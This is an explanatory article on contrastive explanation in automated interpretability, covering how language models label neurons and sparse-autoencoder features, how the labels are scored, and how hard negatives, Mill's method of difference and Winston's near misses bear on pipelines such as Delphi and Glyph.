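# Contrastive explanation of neurons and features: showing a language model activating and hard-negative examples

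## How language models are used to describe neurons and features

Contrastive explanation is a method for describing what a neuron or feature in a neural network responds to. A researcher collects inputs that activate it and similar inputs that don't, then asks a language model to describe the difference between the two sets. The method is part of automated interpretability, in which language models write the labels that researchers used to write by hand after looking through examples for each neuron.

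### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers. A neuron produces one of those numbers, called its activation at that token. The obvious way to learn what a neuron does is to look at the texts on which its activation is highest. But GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons in its feed-forward layers alone, which is too many for people to examine by hand.

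Polysemantic neurons are a bigger problem than the sheer number of neurons. Many neurons activate in several unrelated contexts, so no short label fits them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) describes one proposed cause, superposition. The internal state of Pythia-70M, a small research model, is a list of 512 numbers at each token. Only 512 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, but predicting text well may require many more concepts than that. The model can fit more concepts if their directions overlap, and the overlap does little harm as long as only a few of the concepts occur at once. A single neuron then responds to several concepts.

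A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that serves to undo this packing. Researchers train it on a large store of activations from the model, which itself stays fixed. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, the autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes a list of coefficients, c = ReLU(Mx + b), where training sets M and b, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, over a dictionary of directions f₁, f₂ and so on. Training minimises

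‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many coefficients at once, and α sets the balance between them. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), the dictionary usually has far more entries than the vector has dimensions.

Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and its coefficient is the feature's activation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used several dictionaries in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, including some with about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9b. On average, 30 to 66 of those features are active at a time, depending on the layer. Neurons and features are both units, meaning anything inside a network whose activation we can read for each input.

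Features tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that activates on apostrophes and little else. The single dimension of the model's internal state that best represents apostrophes also responds to other things. The label "apostrophes" would still be wrong for this feature, because it stays off on many of them. Other features respond to the apostrophes in "they'll" and "don't". Decomposing activations into features also loses information. When the researchers replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which means it predicted text less well.

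### The explain-and-score procedure

Automatic labelling of neurons existed for image models before anyone tried it at scale on language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure for language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and applied it to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Besides the model under study, the procedure uses an explainer model, which writes a description of a unit, and a scorer model, which uses that description to predict which inputs activate the unit. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for both.

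*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, the team picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. They chose the strongest because, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, highly activating excerpts led to better explanations than random ones.

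The explainer also needs to know where in an excerpt the neuron fired. Bills and colleagues put each token on its own line, followed by a tab and its activation. This takes four times as many tokens as the plain text, and people find it hard to follow. Lee and colleagues kept the excerpt as plain text and either put square brackets around the active tokens or listed them underneath. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the list raised the average score of the descriptions from 0.17 to 0.21 (a perfect score is 1), but with GPT-4 the format made no significant difference. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, chose double angle brackets, so an excerpt for a feature that responds to idioms contains "he was <<over the moon>> to find".

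The explainer writes one short description based on the marked excerpts. The scorer then receives the description and new excerpts, without the true activations, and predicts the activation at each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Most descriptions scored poorly. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and said that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Cunningham and colleagues ran nearly the same procedure on SAE features, which scored higher on average than neurons, though the advantage shrank in later layers. Individual scores varied widely. Among the first five features in one of their dictionaries, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55 and "actions performed by a subject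 or object" scored −0.11, worse than no description at all. The method is still in use. Neuronpedia, a public website, uses Johnny Lin's adaptation, *oai_token-act-pair*, to describe features in newer models.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The score used by Bills and colleagues is called the simulation score because the scorer simulates the unit token by token. For example, a feature might have true activations of 8, 6, 0, 0 and 0 on the five tokens of "We went home by train". Given the description "words beginning with w", a scorer might predict 9, 9, 0, 0 and 0, which correlates with the true activations at 0.98. Given "verbs of movement", it might predict 0, 9, 0, 0 and 0, and the correlation drops to 0.46.

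Most units are off most of the time, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no activation, in which case a correlation cannot be computed. The usual remedy is to mix strongly activating excerpts with random ones. Cunningham and colleagues used five of each. Estimating the score this way takes less compute, but it also raises the score, since random excerpts alone gave clearly lower values.

Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should instead be tested as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating inputs. An SAE feature is zero on nearly every input, so the most important thing to predict from a description is whether the feature is active. They propose several scores based on this idea and released the code as the Delphi library. Of these scores, later work on contrast uses detection and fuzzing most.

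In detection, the scorer receives the description and a few short texts, and predicts whether each whole text activates the feature. One worked example in the scorer's prompt uses the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The correct answer is yes for a text about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and for one that names a tackle and a guard. It is no for a text about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* and for one about a defensive end, though the description alone is hardly enough to determine the answer for the defensive end. The detection score is the scorer's accuracy over many texts.

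Fuzzing works at the level of tokens. Each text has marks around certain tokens, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right place. With the same football description, marks around "tight end" are right, but marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on offensive line coaches are wrong, even though the sentence is about football.

In EleutherAI's first version of these tests, detection used fifty activating texts, five from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and twenty random texts that did not activate it. Fuzzing used seventy activating texts, with the wrong tokens marked in twenty of them. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature. Both tests need less than a fifth of the tokens that simulation needs for the same number of texts. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of the descriptions, with a rank correlation of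 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The same description can score very differently on detection and fuzzing. One feature in Gemma 2 9b activates on the word "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". The explainer described it as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. This description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, where marks indicate the verb, and 0.43 on detection, where the scorer sees the whole sentence without marks. The description identified the token correctly but was too vague about the context.

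### How activating examples mislead

In the standard procedure, the explainer receives only inputs that activate the unit. These include inactive tokens around the active ones, but no input where the unit stays inactive throughout. A description based on these inputs is a positive-only explanation, and it can be wrong even when it fits every example.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly have a cat in them. The explainer, here a vision-language model, gets a grid of such pictures and answers "cat". The grid fits "cat", "carton" and "cat in a carton" equally well, and the cat is the most noticeable thing in the pictures. A neuron for spiderwebs can get the label "spider" in the same way.

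Explanations of neurons in language models can also be too broad. Bills and colleagues credit their co-author Leo Gao with being the first to notice this in their explanations, and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. EleutherAI use a similar feature, which activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", to distinguish two kinds of error. The description "the word stop" covers every activating text but also many others, so it has high recall (the share of activating inputs that the description covers) but low precision (the share of covered inputs that activate the unit). The description "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "won't stop".

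A wider choice of activating examples helps with some of this. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest examples led the explainer to describe a buffer that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range of activation added "buff" and "Buffy" to the description, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But for another feature, the strongest examples gave a clear description about food and leftovers, with a detection score of 0.89, while the wider sample gave a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Neither set of examples shows the explainer where the unit stays off.

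### Contrastive explanation and its negatives

A contrastive prompt gives the explainer model two labelled sets, inputs that activate the unit (positives) and inputs that do not (negatives), with an instruction to describe what the positives have that the negatives lack. Suppose a neuron responds to cartons, and its positives show cats in cartons. If the negatives include cats on sofas and lawns, "cat" no longer separates the sets, but "carton" does.

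The result depends on which negatives the prompt contains. A random negative is a non-activating input chosen without regard to its content, which for the "don't stop" feature might be a recipe or a football report. Such texts are easy to collect but help little in explaining the feature, since they differ from the positives in almost every way. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their corpus, so a random text will seldom contain the token in question, and without that token it cannot show whether the feature responds to the token everywhere or only in a certain context.

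Random texts in a scoring test have the same weakness, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show with a small calculation in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description says "2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but the test can reveal the error only if one of its five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise, the description can get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues then tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, using new sentences written to contain what each description named and others taken from text that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50. Among these neurons, the original score did not usefully predict which descriptions would do well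 on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

A hard negative is a non-activating input chosen because it resembles the activating examples. For the "don't stop" feature, "the bus stop" and "please stop" would be hard negatives. Researchers have measured resemblance in several ways. For each strongly activating image, Bouanani and colleagues use a separate image model to find the most similar image among those on which the neuron's activation is below its average. Their negatives may therefore still activate the neuron weakly. EleutherAI instead looked for features whose directions in the dictionary are close to that of the feature under study, and used texts that activate those neighbouring features. They noted that a text can activate both the feature under study and its neighbour, in which case it is not a negative.

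Hard negatives come from a corpus, so no one controls how they differ from the positives. A counterfactual example is an input that someone generates or edits so that it differs from another only in the supposed concept. For example, one could change "don't stop" to "don't pause" and keep the rest of the sentence. EleutherAI suggest edits of this sort, which replace the active tokens with synonyms or change words in the context around them. For images, Atkinson and Feucht describe an automated system called MAIA that can edit a picture on instruction and measure the activation again. We only know whether an edited input is a negative after running it through the network. If "don't pause" also activates the feature, it is a positive, and the description has to be broadened. OpenAI already tested candidates in the first paper, and reports that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples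 and then revised its descriptions based on the activations.

Two other techniques have similar names. Contrastive feature search starts from a known concept and looks for the features that represent it, whereas contrastive explanation starts from a unit and looks for words to describe it. Mukherjee describes a contrastive feature search on the genome model Evo 2 that subtracts the average feature activations on non-coding DNA from those on coding DNA and keeps the ten or so largest differences. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) uses pairs of contrasting stories to grade how interpretable a whole sparse autoencoder is, without a language model as judge.

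## Why negative examples should help: the logical argument and its conditions

Even without experiments, there is a logical reason to expect contrastive prompts to help. Many descriptions fit any set of activating examples, and similar inputs that don't activate the unit can rule out the wrong ones. Philosophers and computer scientists worked out this argument long before anyone applied it to neurons, and they knew some of the ways it fails.

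### The elimination argument

A description of a unit is in effect a rule that predicts whether the unit is active on any given text. It fits a set of examples if it predicts activation on all of the positives and none of the negatives.

Some of the descriptions that fit any given set of positive examples are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Its earlier automatic label was third-person singular verbs. "Hates" is such a verb, so the label fits every title that activates the feature, but texts written to match the label did not activate it. Another feature responds to text about the programming language Dart, but Neuronpedia had labelled it as web development instructions. Texts written from that broader label did not activate the feature either.

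A negative example eliminates every description that wrongly predicts activation on it. If the first feature stays off on "She hates mornings", it cannot be a feature for third-person singular verbs. Tom Mitchell formalised this idea in 1982, in work that *Logical settings for concept learning from incomplete examples in First Order Logic* summarises. The learner starts with every hypothesis it can express. Each example, positive or negative, removes the hypotheses that conflict with it, so the remaining set, called the version space, never grows as examples are added.

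A positive example rules out descriptions too narrow to cover it, while a negative example rules out descriptions that wrongly include it. Contrast therefore helps correct labels that are too broad. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow for the "don't stop" feature, so only a positive example containing "won't stop" can correct it.

A negative example is useful when it rules out a description that is still plausible. Most random texts rule out none, because no plausible description covers them, but a hard negative often has the property that a wrong description names. *Optimal Learning of Specifications from Examples* (2016) describes a program that learns rules by questioning its user and searches for such cases. To test whether a rule is too general, it shows the user an example that satisfies the rule but none of the narrower concepts under it. If the user rejects the example,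 the rule is too general.

### An invented example

Suppose a feature activates only on month names in event announcements. Three invented texts that activate it are "Join us on 14 March for the spring fair", "The jazz festival returns in July" and "Tickets for the October reading are on sale".

An explainer might consider four descriptions: "months", "dates" (any mention of a day, month or year), "event announcements" and "months in event announcements". All four fit, because each text announces an event and names a month, and a month name counts as a date. More positive examples would not help, because any text that activates this feature will fit all four descriptions. An explainer shown only positive examples therefore has to choose on some other basis, such as which description sounds most natural.

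The table gives the prediction of each description for one of the positives and three negatives.

| Text | "months" | "dates" | "event announcements" | "months in event announcements" | The feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The jazz festival returns in July" | on | on | on | on | on |
| "Simmer the onions until they soften" | off | off | off | off | off |
| "The May figures were revised" | on | on | off | off | off |
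| "The concert begins at eight" | off | off | on | off | off |

The sentence about cooking eliminates nothing, since all four descriptions correctly predict that the feature stays off. "The May figures were revised" contains a month, and therefore a date, but announces no event, so it eliminates "months" and "dates". "The concert begins at eight" announces an event without a month, so it eliminates "event announcements" and leaves only "months in event announcements".

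Random negatives could in principle also show that an explanation is wrong, but they usually miss a mistake that few texts would reveal. If one text in 20 mentions a month without announcing an event, ten random negatives have about a 40% chance of including one. If only one text in 500 announces an event without mentioning a month, the chance is about 2%.

In a simple model, a negative example eliminates more candidate descriptions the more closely it resembles the positives. Suppose the positives share ten properties, such as mentioning a month, announcing an event and looking ahead in time. The right description requires some combination of these properties, but we don't know which. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, including the empty one, which predicts activation on every text. A negative that lacks only one property, say the month, eliminates the 512 combinations that leave it out,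 or half the total. In general, a negative that lacks *m* of the properties eliminates a share of 1/2ᵐ. One that lacks five eliminates 32 combinations, about 3%, and an unrelated text, such as a recipe, that lacks all ten eliminates only the empty combination.

Counterfactual examples are appealing under the same model. Editing a positive example to remove one property halves the list of candidate combinations, whether or not the unit activates. If the unit stays off, the property is required. If it still activates, the edited text is a new positive, and every combination that requires the property is ruled out. Ten such edits would identify the right combination. Real cases are messier because the candidates are not equally plausible and an edit to a sentence seldom changes only one property.

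### Mill's method of difference

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described both ways of using examples in *A System of Logic* (1843). In his method of agreement, an investigator compares cases in which something happens and looks for what they share. Mill's example is crystallisation, where the cases differ in many ways but a solid forms out of a liquid in all of them. In his method of difference, the investigator compares a case in which something happens with a similar case in which it does not. Mill writes that we know a gunshot killed a man because he was full of life just before it and nothing had changed except the wound.

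An explanation based only on activating examples uses Mill's method of agreement, which lets us rule out any circumstance that is absent from some case where the effect occurs. A contrastive prompt with hard negatives adds his method of difference, which shows that a circumstance matters if the effect disappears when we remove it. Mill described both as methods of elimination, but he considered the method of difference much more powerful, and the only one of the two that could establish a cause with certainty from direct experience.

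The method of difference also requires more of the examples, because the two cases must match in every respect except one, apart from details already known to be irrelevant. Mill thought that such pairs very seldom occur in nature. Experimenters make their own by changing one thing in a known situation. A corpus, like nature, may lack such pairs. For example, it may contain no text that differs from "The jazz festival returns in July" only in the month.

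Someone studying a neural network has an advantage over Mill's naturalist because they can run the network on any text and read its activations directly. But it is hard to change only one thing in a sentence. Replacing "July" with "summer" removes the month name, makes the date vaguer, and changes the rhythm of the sentence. If the feature then turns off, any of these changes could be the reason, although some are much more likely than others.

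Mill proposed a joint method of agreement and difference for situations without matched pairs. The investigator collects several cases with the effect that have only one circumstance in common, and several cases without the effect that have nothing in common except the absence of that circumstance. Most contrastive prompts are closer to this method, since they compare a set of positives with a set of negatives. Mill ranked it below the direct method of difference because he thought nobody could be sure that the negatives share only that one absence.

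### Winston's near misses

The idea entered machine learning in 1970 with Patrick Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, which presented a program that learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, explain how the program learned what an arch is.

The first scene was an arch made of two upright blocks with a third lying across them. The program stored it as a network of objects and relations, such as "supports". In the second scene, the uprights touched each other. The program matched this scene to the arch, its closest stored model, and recorded the difference. When its teacher said that the scene was not an arch, the program added a rule that the uprights must not touch. The third scene lacked the support relations and was not an arch either, so the program made support a requirement.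 The fourth had a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the teacher accepted it as an arch. The program then searched for the smallest stored class that contained both shapes, and generalized the top to any prism.

The second and third scenes are what Winston called near misses, negatives that differ from the concept in very few ways. In a 2010 lecture at MIT, Winston explained why they are so useful. A visitor from Mars who sees one arch learns which things might matter, but not which of them do. A near miss differs from the arch in only one way, so the visitor learns something definite from a single example.

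A negative example is harder to learn from when it differs from the positive example in two ways instead of one. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) uses Winston's arches to compare near misses with far misses. In one near miss, the pillars meet but everything else matches the arch. In a far miss, the pillars meet and the roof also has a different shape, so a learner cannot tell whether the pillars or the roof disqualify it.

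People also teach this way. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), participants taught rules about strings of characters by giving examples. They tended to choose negatives that almost satisfied the rule, and often seemed to make them by lightly editing a positive. For a rule about American zip codes, which have five digits, one participant gave 12345 as a positive and then 1234 as a negative.

A teacher can do this because they already know the concept. A researcher trying to explain a unit doesn't, and has to choose negatives by a general measure of resemblance or by guessing what the unit might respond to. *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses* (2023) distinguishes selecting the most similar example of another class from creating a new example by the smallest possible change. Hard negatives from a corpus are selected, while counterfactual examples are created. Neither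 approach guarantees that the difference is the one a good teacher would have picked.

### How contrast can mislead

The elimination argument can fail in several ways even if the explainer reasons well, and researchers have found real features on which it does.

Eliminating wrong descriptions does not supply the right one. Suppose a feature activates on words with a double letter, such as "coffee", "letter" and "summer". The negatives "tea", "envelope" and "winter" eliminate descriptions about drinks, post and seasons. An explainer that considers only the meanings of words will then try a more complicated description about meaning, and more negatives of this kind will not lead it to consider spelling. Winston's program had a strict version of this problem, because its concepts could use only the relations and classes it already had. Minsky and Papert note that if the program had seen an arch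 with a pyramid on top, it would have concluded that the top could be any object, because it knew no smaller class that contained both bricks and pyramids. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) likewise describes the program's vocabulary as effectively closed. A language model has a far larger vocabulary, so it could usually write the right description. But a contrastive prompt does not make the model list and eliminate every candidate, and it may never come up with the right one.

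The feature must also be inactive on the negative examples. Mitchell's procedure assumes that every label is correct, and one wrong label can permanently eliminate the right description. Suppose the month feature reaches an activation of 20 on concert announcements and 6 on lecture announcements, and a researcher counts everything below 10 as negative. "The May lecture is free" then becomes a negative and eliminates "months in event announcements", so the explainer may produce "months in concert announcements" instead. That description fits the feature's strong activations but leaves out its weaker activations on lectures.

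A language model might overlook a single odd example, but a threshold mislabels every weak activation in the same way. SAE features with a ReLU have an exact zero, so researchers can avoid this problem by using only texts where the activation is zero throughout. Many neurons have no such clear boundary. Even with SAE features, the way a prompt marks its tokens can hide weak activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) marks the stretches of text where activation reaches at least 60% of the example's maximum, so a word at 50% looks the same as a word at zero. Anyone who treated unmarked words as inactive would be using false negatives.

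The negatives may also all differ from the positives in some accidental way. Suppose every negative for the month feature comes from company reports, such as "The May figures were revised" and "Sales fell in June". These are in the past tense, whereas the positives are announcements about the future. The description "months in sentences about the future" then separates the two sets as perfectly as the right description does. A negative such as "The new tax rules take effect in April" would rule out the wrong description. Adding more company reports would not rule it out, and might make the accidental difference look more convincing.

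A teaching session published by MIT OpenCourseWare includes a similar case for Winston's program. The program sees a series of lamps that all happen to be blue, and its model places no condition on colour. It then sees a red lamp that otherwise matches the model, and its teacher rejects the lamp. The program may now require lamps to be blue. This conclusion is sensible if colour was the only difference. But if the teacher rejected the lamp because its switch was broken, and the program cannot represent switches, it will draw the same conclusion.

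For some units, no single difference separates the positives from the negatives. Imagine a neuron that activates on month names and on knitting terms. Its positives include "The fair is in July" and "Purl two, then turn". The only property these share that ordinary prose lacks is something as vague as "specific terms". An explainer asked for the difference may give that vague label or name only the more frequent trigger. Experiments on single texts can also mislead. If we remove the month from "Purl two rows before May", the knitting terms keep the neuron active, so months seem not to matter.

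Polysemantic neurons are the usual example of units with several triggers, but SAE features can have several too. *SAGE* (2025) criticises methods that write one explanation in a single pass for failing to account for these features' multiple triggers.

The obvious solution is to allow descriptions with "or" in them. Later learning programs could do this, including the one in Connell and Brady's *Generating and Generalizing Models of Visual Objects* (1985), which was built on a modified version of one of Winston's programs. But if a description can have any number of alternatives, a plain list of the positives always fits, and no genuine negative example can rule it out. Such a list also doesn't predict activations on new texts. Winston's program avoided this when it replaced "brick or wedge" with "prism", at the risk of covering too much. An explainer has to make the same choice between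 a list and a generalisation, and for a unit with two unrelated triggers, a short list is the right answer.

Compound concepts cause a subtler error. Suppose all the negatives for the month feature are event announcements without a month: "The concert begins at eight", "Doors open on Friday" and "The fair returns next week". Two descriptions from the table still fit, "months" and "months in event announcements", so by elimination alone the explainer should keep both. But the explainer is asked what the positives have that the negatives lack, and the literal answer is a month. It therefore leaves the event out of the description because the negatives share it, even though the feature activates only when the event is present. This error is called over-projection, and experiments on image models have measured it.

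Mill allows that the one circumstance in which two cases differ may be the whole cause or only "an indispensable part of the cause". A month is necessary to activate this feature but not sufficient. For the description to include both the month and the event, the prompt needs one negative example without the month and another without the event. A search for similar texts may well return only negatives without the month, because texts about events tend to resemble other texts about events. These close matches can then lead the model to leave the event out of its description.

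## What working pipelines show the explainer

An explainer can rule out a description only if its prompt includes an input that contradicts that description, so pipeline builders must decide which non-activating inputs to show. Some pipelines show none. For example, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, one of the website's prompts for labelling features, gives the explainer the most strongly activating tokens and the text around them, cut to 24 tokens, and requires a concise answer. Other pipelines include negatives but obtain them in very different ways.

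### Hard negatives in Delphi

EleutherAI's Delphi library first runs a language model and its SAE over a large body of text. EleutherAI recommends at least ten million tokens in the documentation. The library stores the text, the activations and where they occur, so later steps don't need to run the model again. It then cuts the text into passages and divides them into one set for writing descriptions and another for testing those descriptions.

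Delphi finds hard negatives by looking for the non-activating passages whose embeddings are closest to those of activating passages. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The documented example uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose sentence model. Delphi indexes the embeddings with FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, and can save them for later runs.

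The ContrastiveExplainer puts activating and non-activating passages into one prompt. EleutherAI includes the non-activating passages to make the explainer less likely to name something that also occurs where the feature is inactive. The example settings allow up to 15 activating passages and up to 5 non-activating ones, so the non-activating ones make the prompt about a third longer. The example also sets a threshold of 0.3. The documentation doesn't define it, but it probably controls how active a token must be before the prompt marks it.

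Searching for negatives can find rare ones. In the documented example, passages are up to 256 tokens long, so ten million tokens make about 39,000 passages. If one passage in 500 announces an event without naming a month, a random sample of five will almost certainly contain none of these. But the store would contain about 78, and the search could find five of them if their embeddings are close enough to those of the positives.

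Contrast is optional in Delphi. When users choose FAISS as the source of non-activating passages, the library automatically switches to the ContrastiveExplainer. The basic command in the documentation, which labels 100 features of a small model, does not use contrast.

The scorer also needs non-activating passages, which it takes from the feature's own record in the documented example. It is unclear whether the explainer has already seen some of these passages, which could affect the score. The documentation shows that hard negatives are easy to add to an existing pipeline, but it does not quote the contrastive prompt. It also does not compare the ContrastiveExplainer with the default explainer, so it does not show whether hard negatives improve the descriptions.

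### Similar meaning or the same words

A passage's embedding mostly reflects its topic, which limits the mistakes that Delphi's negatives can correct. Suppose the positives for the "don't stop" feature are mostly song lyrics and encouragement to runners. The closest non-activating passages will probably also be about perseverance, with phrases such as "keep going". These rule out "encouragement" as a description, but they can't rule out "the word stop" unless one of them contains the word.

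A hard negative would be a passage with "the bus stop" or "please stop", which shares a word with the positives but not their subject. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reportedly included negatives of this kind in their prompt for *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early and influential paper on SAEs, using texts in which the feature's strongest tokens appear in other contexts. Such texts are easy to find by searching for the token, without embeddings, but researchers still have to check that the feature is inactive on them.

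Negatives that share words with the activating examples can also cause the over-projection error. If every negative contains "stop", an explainer that looks for the difference may answer "negation" and leave out "stop".

The two kinds of search therefore correct different mistakes. For the month feature, a search by token would find months mentioned outside event announcements, which a search by meaning tends to miss. A pipeline with room for only five negatives could still include both kinds, but Delphi's documented method searches only by meaning.

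### Random negatives from a narrow corpus

Random negatives are more useful if the whole corpus is about one subject. HypotheSAEs (Movva et al., 2025) uses SAE features to find properties of texts that predict an outcome. It reportedly shows the explainer strongly activating texts alongside texts that do not activate the feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall et al., 2026) cites one of its features, "mentions issues related to food safety", which predicted lower restaurant ratings. In a corpus of restaurant reviews, even a random negative is a restaurant review, so it can rule out explanations such as "restaurant reviews" or "opinions about food", which a random web page could not.

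In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use random negatives in medicine. They trained SAEs on embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and looked for features that predict later disease. Of 4,285 features, 397 were significantly associated with at least one later disease. To save tokens, the researchers had the explainer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describe only these.

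For each feature, the pipeline draws 20 patients at random from the top quarter of positive activations and another 20 from patients whose activation is zero or close to it. The radiology reports average about 400 tokens, so 20 of them can add about 8,000 tokens to a prompt.

The prompt describes the reference patients as people from the larger dataset who are not in the cohort. The explainer has to find one or two characteristics that are shared by more than 80% of the cohort and unusual enough to be informative. "No evidence of bowel obstruction", for example, is too common. The description should cover as much of the cohort as possible without fitting many of the reference patients. The explainer may join characteristics with "and", or with "or" if there are several possibilities, as when a feature has two triggers.

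Holland and colleagues call the contrast essential because it directs the explainer to what is specific to the feature rather than what is common among patients. This makes sense for their data, since every radiology report covers the same organs, from the lower chest to the skeleton, and any 20 reports therefore have a lot in common. Reports from 20 other patients show which of the shared findings are routine.

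Random patients are less helpful for telling related conditions apart. One Glyph feature responds to ascites, which is fluid in the abdomen. Another responds to ascites combined with swelling throughout the body and fluid around the lungs, and the two features' activations correlate at 0.61. A patient with fluid around the lungs but none in the abdomen would help the explainer separate "ascites" from "fluid build-up", but the sampling doesn't make such a patient likely to appear.

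Some of Glyph's labels are consistent with this problem. In a sample answer from a chat tool built on Glyph, laboratory features L62 and L94 are both labelled "Low serum albumin", and the labels for L34 and L87 both combine low albumin with anaemia. The tool may shorten the full descriptions, and some of these features may be near-duplicates. But if the features do differ, the explainer is unlikely to find the difference from 20 random patients. Patients who activate L62 but not L94 would be better negatives for L94.

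An activation of zero can also be misleading. Glyph's SAEs keep each patient's 40 highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. A patient with many illnesses could have mild ascites but get a zero on the ascites feature because 40 other features scored higher, and could then appear in the prompt as a negative. One such case among 20 random patients probably does little harm. Hard negatives would make the problem worse, because a search for the most similar non-activating patients would be more likely to pick up such cases. Judging by its name, the SAE in Delphi's basic example works the same way and keeps 32 features at a time.

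### How well Glyph's descriptions work

To test a description, Holland and colleagues show the model 20 new patients from each group in random order and tell it that exactly half belong to the cohort. They count a feature as interpretable if the model sorts at least 75% of the patients correctly, where guessing would get about 50%. Among the features from radiology reports, 88.6% passed on new patients from the same hospital. At two other sites, 76.6% and 86.7% passed.

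Only 52.5% of the features from CT images were interpretable. The explainer for these features is given the radiology reports that accompany the scans, not the scans, so it can miss anything that radiologists do not usually write down. One feature, I76, failed the test, but radiologists who looked at the scans saw that it activates on patients whose bowel loops are badly swollen and full of fluid. Different negatives would not have helped, because the reports did not reliably contain the relevant information.

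It is hard to tell from these pass rates whether contrast helps. The non-activating patients in the test are random too, so a label that is slightly too broad can still pass. For example, "low serum albumin" would separate activating patients from most random ones even if the feature responded only to a severe shortage. The ablations in the paper's supplement compare different kinds of SAE but do not vary the prompt. Descriptions written with reference patients often work on new patients, but we cannot tell how many would have worked without the reference patients.

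### Activation bands in a detector of AI text

Dugan and colleagues include inactive texts in their prompt but don't ask the explainer to contrast them with the activating ones. They wanted to build a detector of AI-written text whose decisions people can check. The detector uses only SAE features whose descriptions score well, taken from Gemma 2 2b, a small language model.

Their pipeline sorts documents into bands by the feature's highest activation in each document, with a separate band for documents where it stays inactive. It takes documents from each band, cuts them to about 20 tokens on either side of the token with the highest activation, and marks every token whose activation is more than 10% of the feature's maximum. The explainer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gets ten of these snippets, grouped by band.

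The published example is for a feature that activates on a slash inside links to arXiv, a website for scientific preprints. The upper bands consist of such links. The lowest active band has links to two scientific publishers' websites, and these links have no marks because the activations are so weak. The two inactive snippets are prose from peer reviews and contain no links.

The inactive snippets rule out almost nothing here, because no plausible description of the feature would predict activation on prose without a link. They could not rule out "links to websites", for example, but a link to a news site that did not activate the feature would have.

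The weak band is more informative because it shows that other academic links also activate the feature weakly. But the feature's short description, "arxiv url path indicators", leaves these links out. The researchers also prompt for a longer description with a sentence about the weaker activations, but they use only the short version for scoring, which is limited to 20 words.

The prompt describes the documents as grouped by activation strength and lists several possible kinds of description, from punctuation marks to broad concepts. It instructs the explainer to be specific, but not so specific that most of the examples no longer fit. It does not mention comparing active documents with inactive ones, but a capable explainer may compare them anyway, because the last group is labeled as not activating the feature.

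The scorer receives the description and 50 other snippets and guesses which band each snippet came from. The score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bands. On a dataset of peer reviews, 65,153 features from a ready-made set of SAEs had descriptions with a positive score, and 22,332 of these scored above 0.7. Including an inactive band is therefore practical for tens of thousands of features. But the score depends on ranking the active bands correctly as well as on separating active from inactive snippets, so a high score is only weak evidence of precision.

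Dugan and colleagues also checked their descriptions by editing documents. They gave a language model a document and the full description of one of its features, and had the model rewrite the document without that feature. They then compared the change in the detector's output with the change from setting the feature to zero inside the detector. The rank correlation between the two changes was 0.78 for the worst-scoring quarter of the features tested (scores of 0.70 to 0.71) and 0.87 for the best-scoring quarter (scores of at least 0.75).

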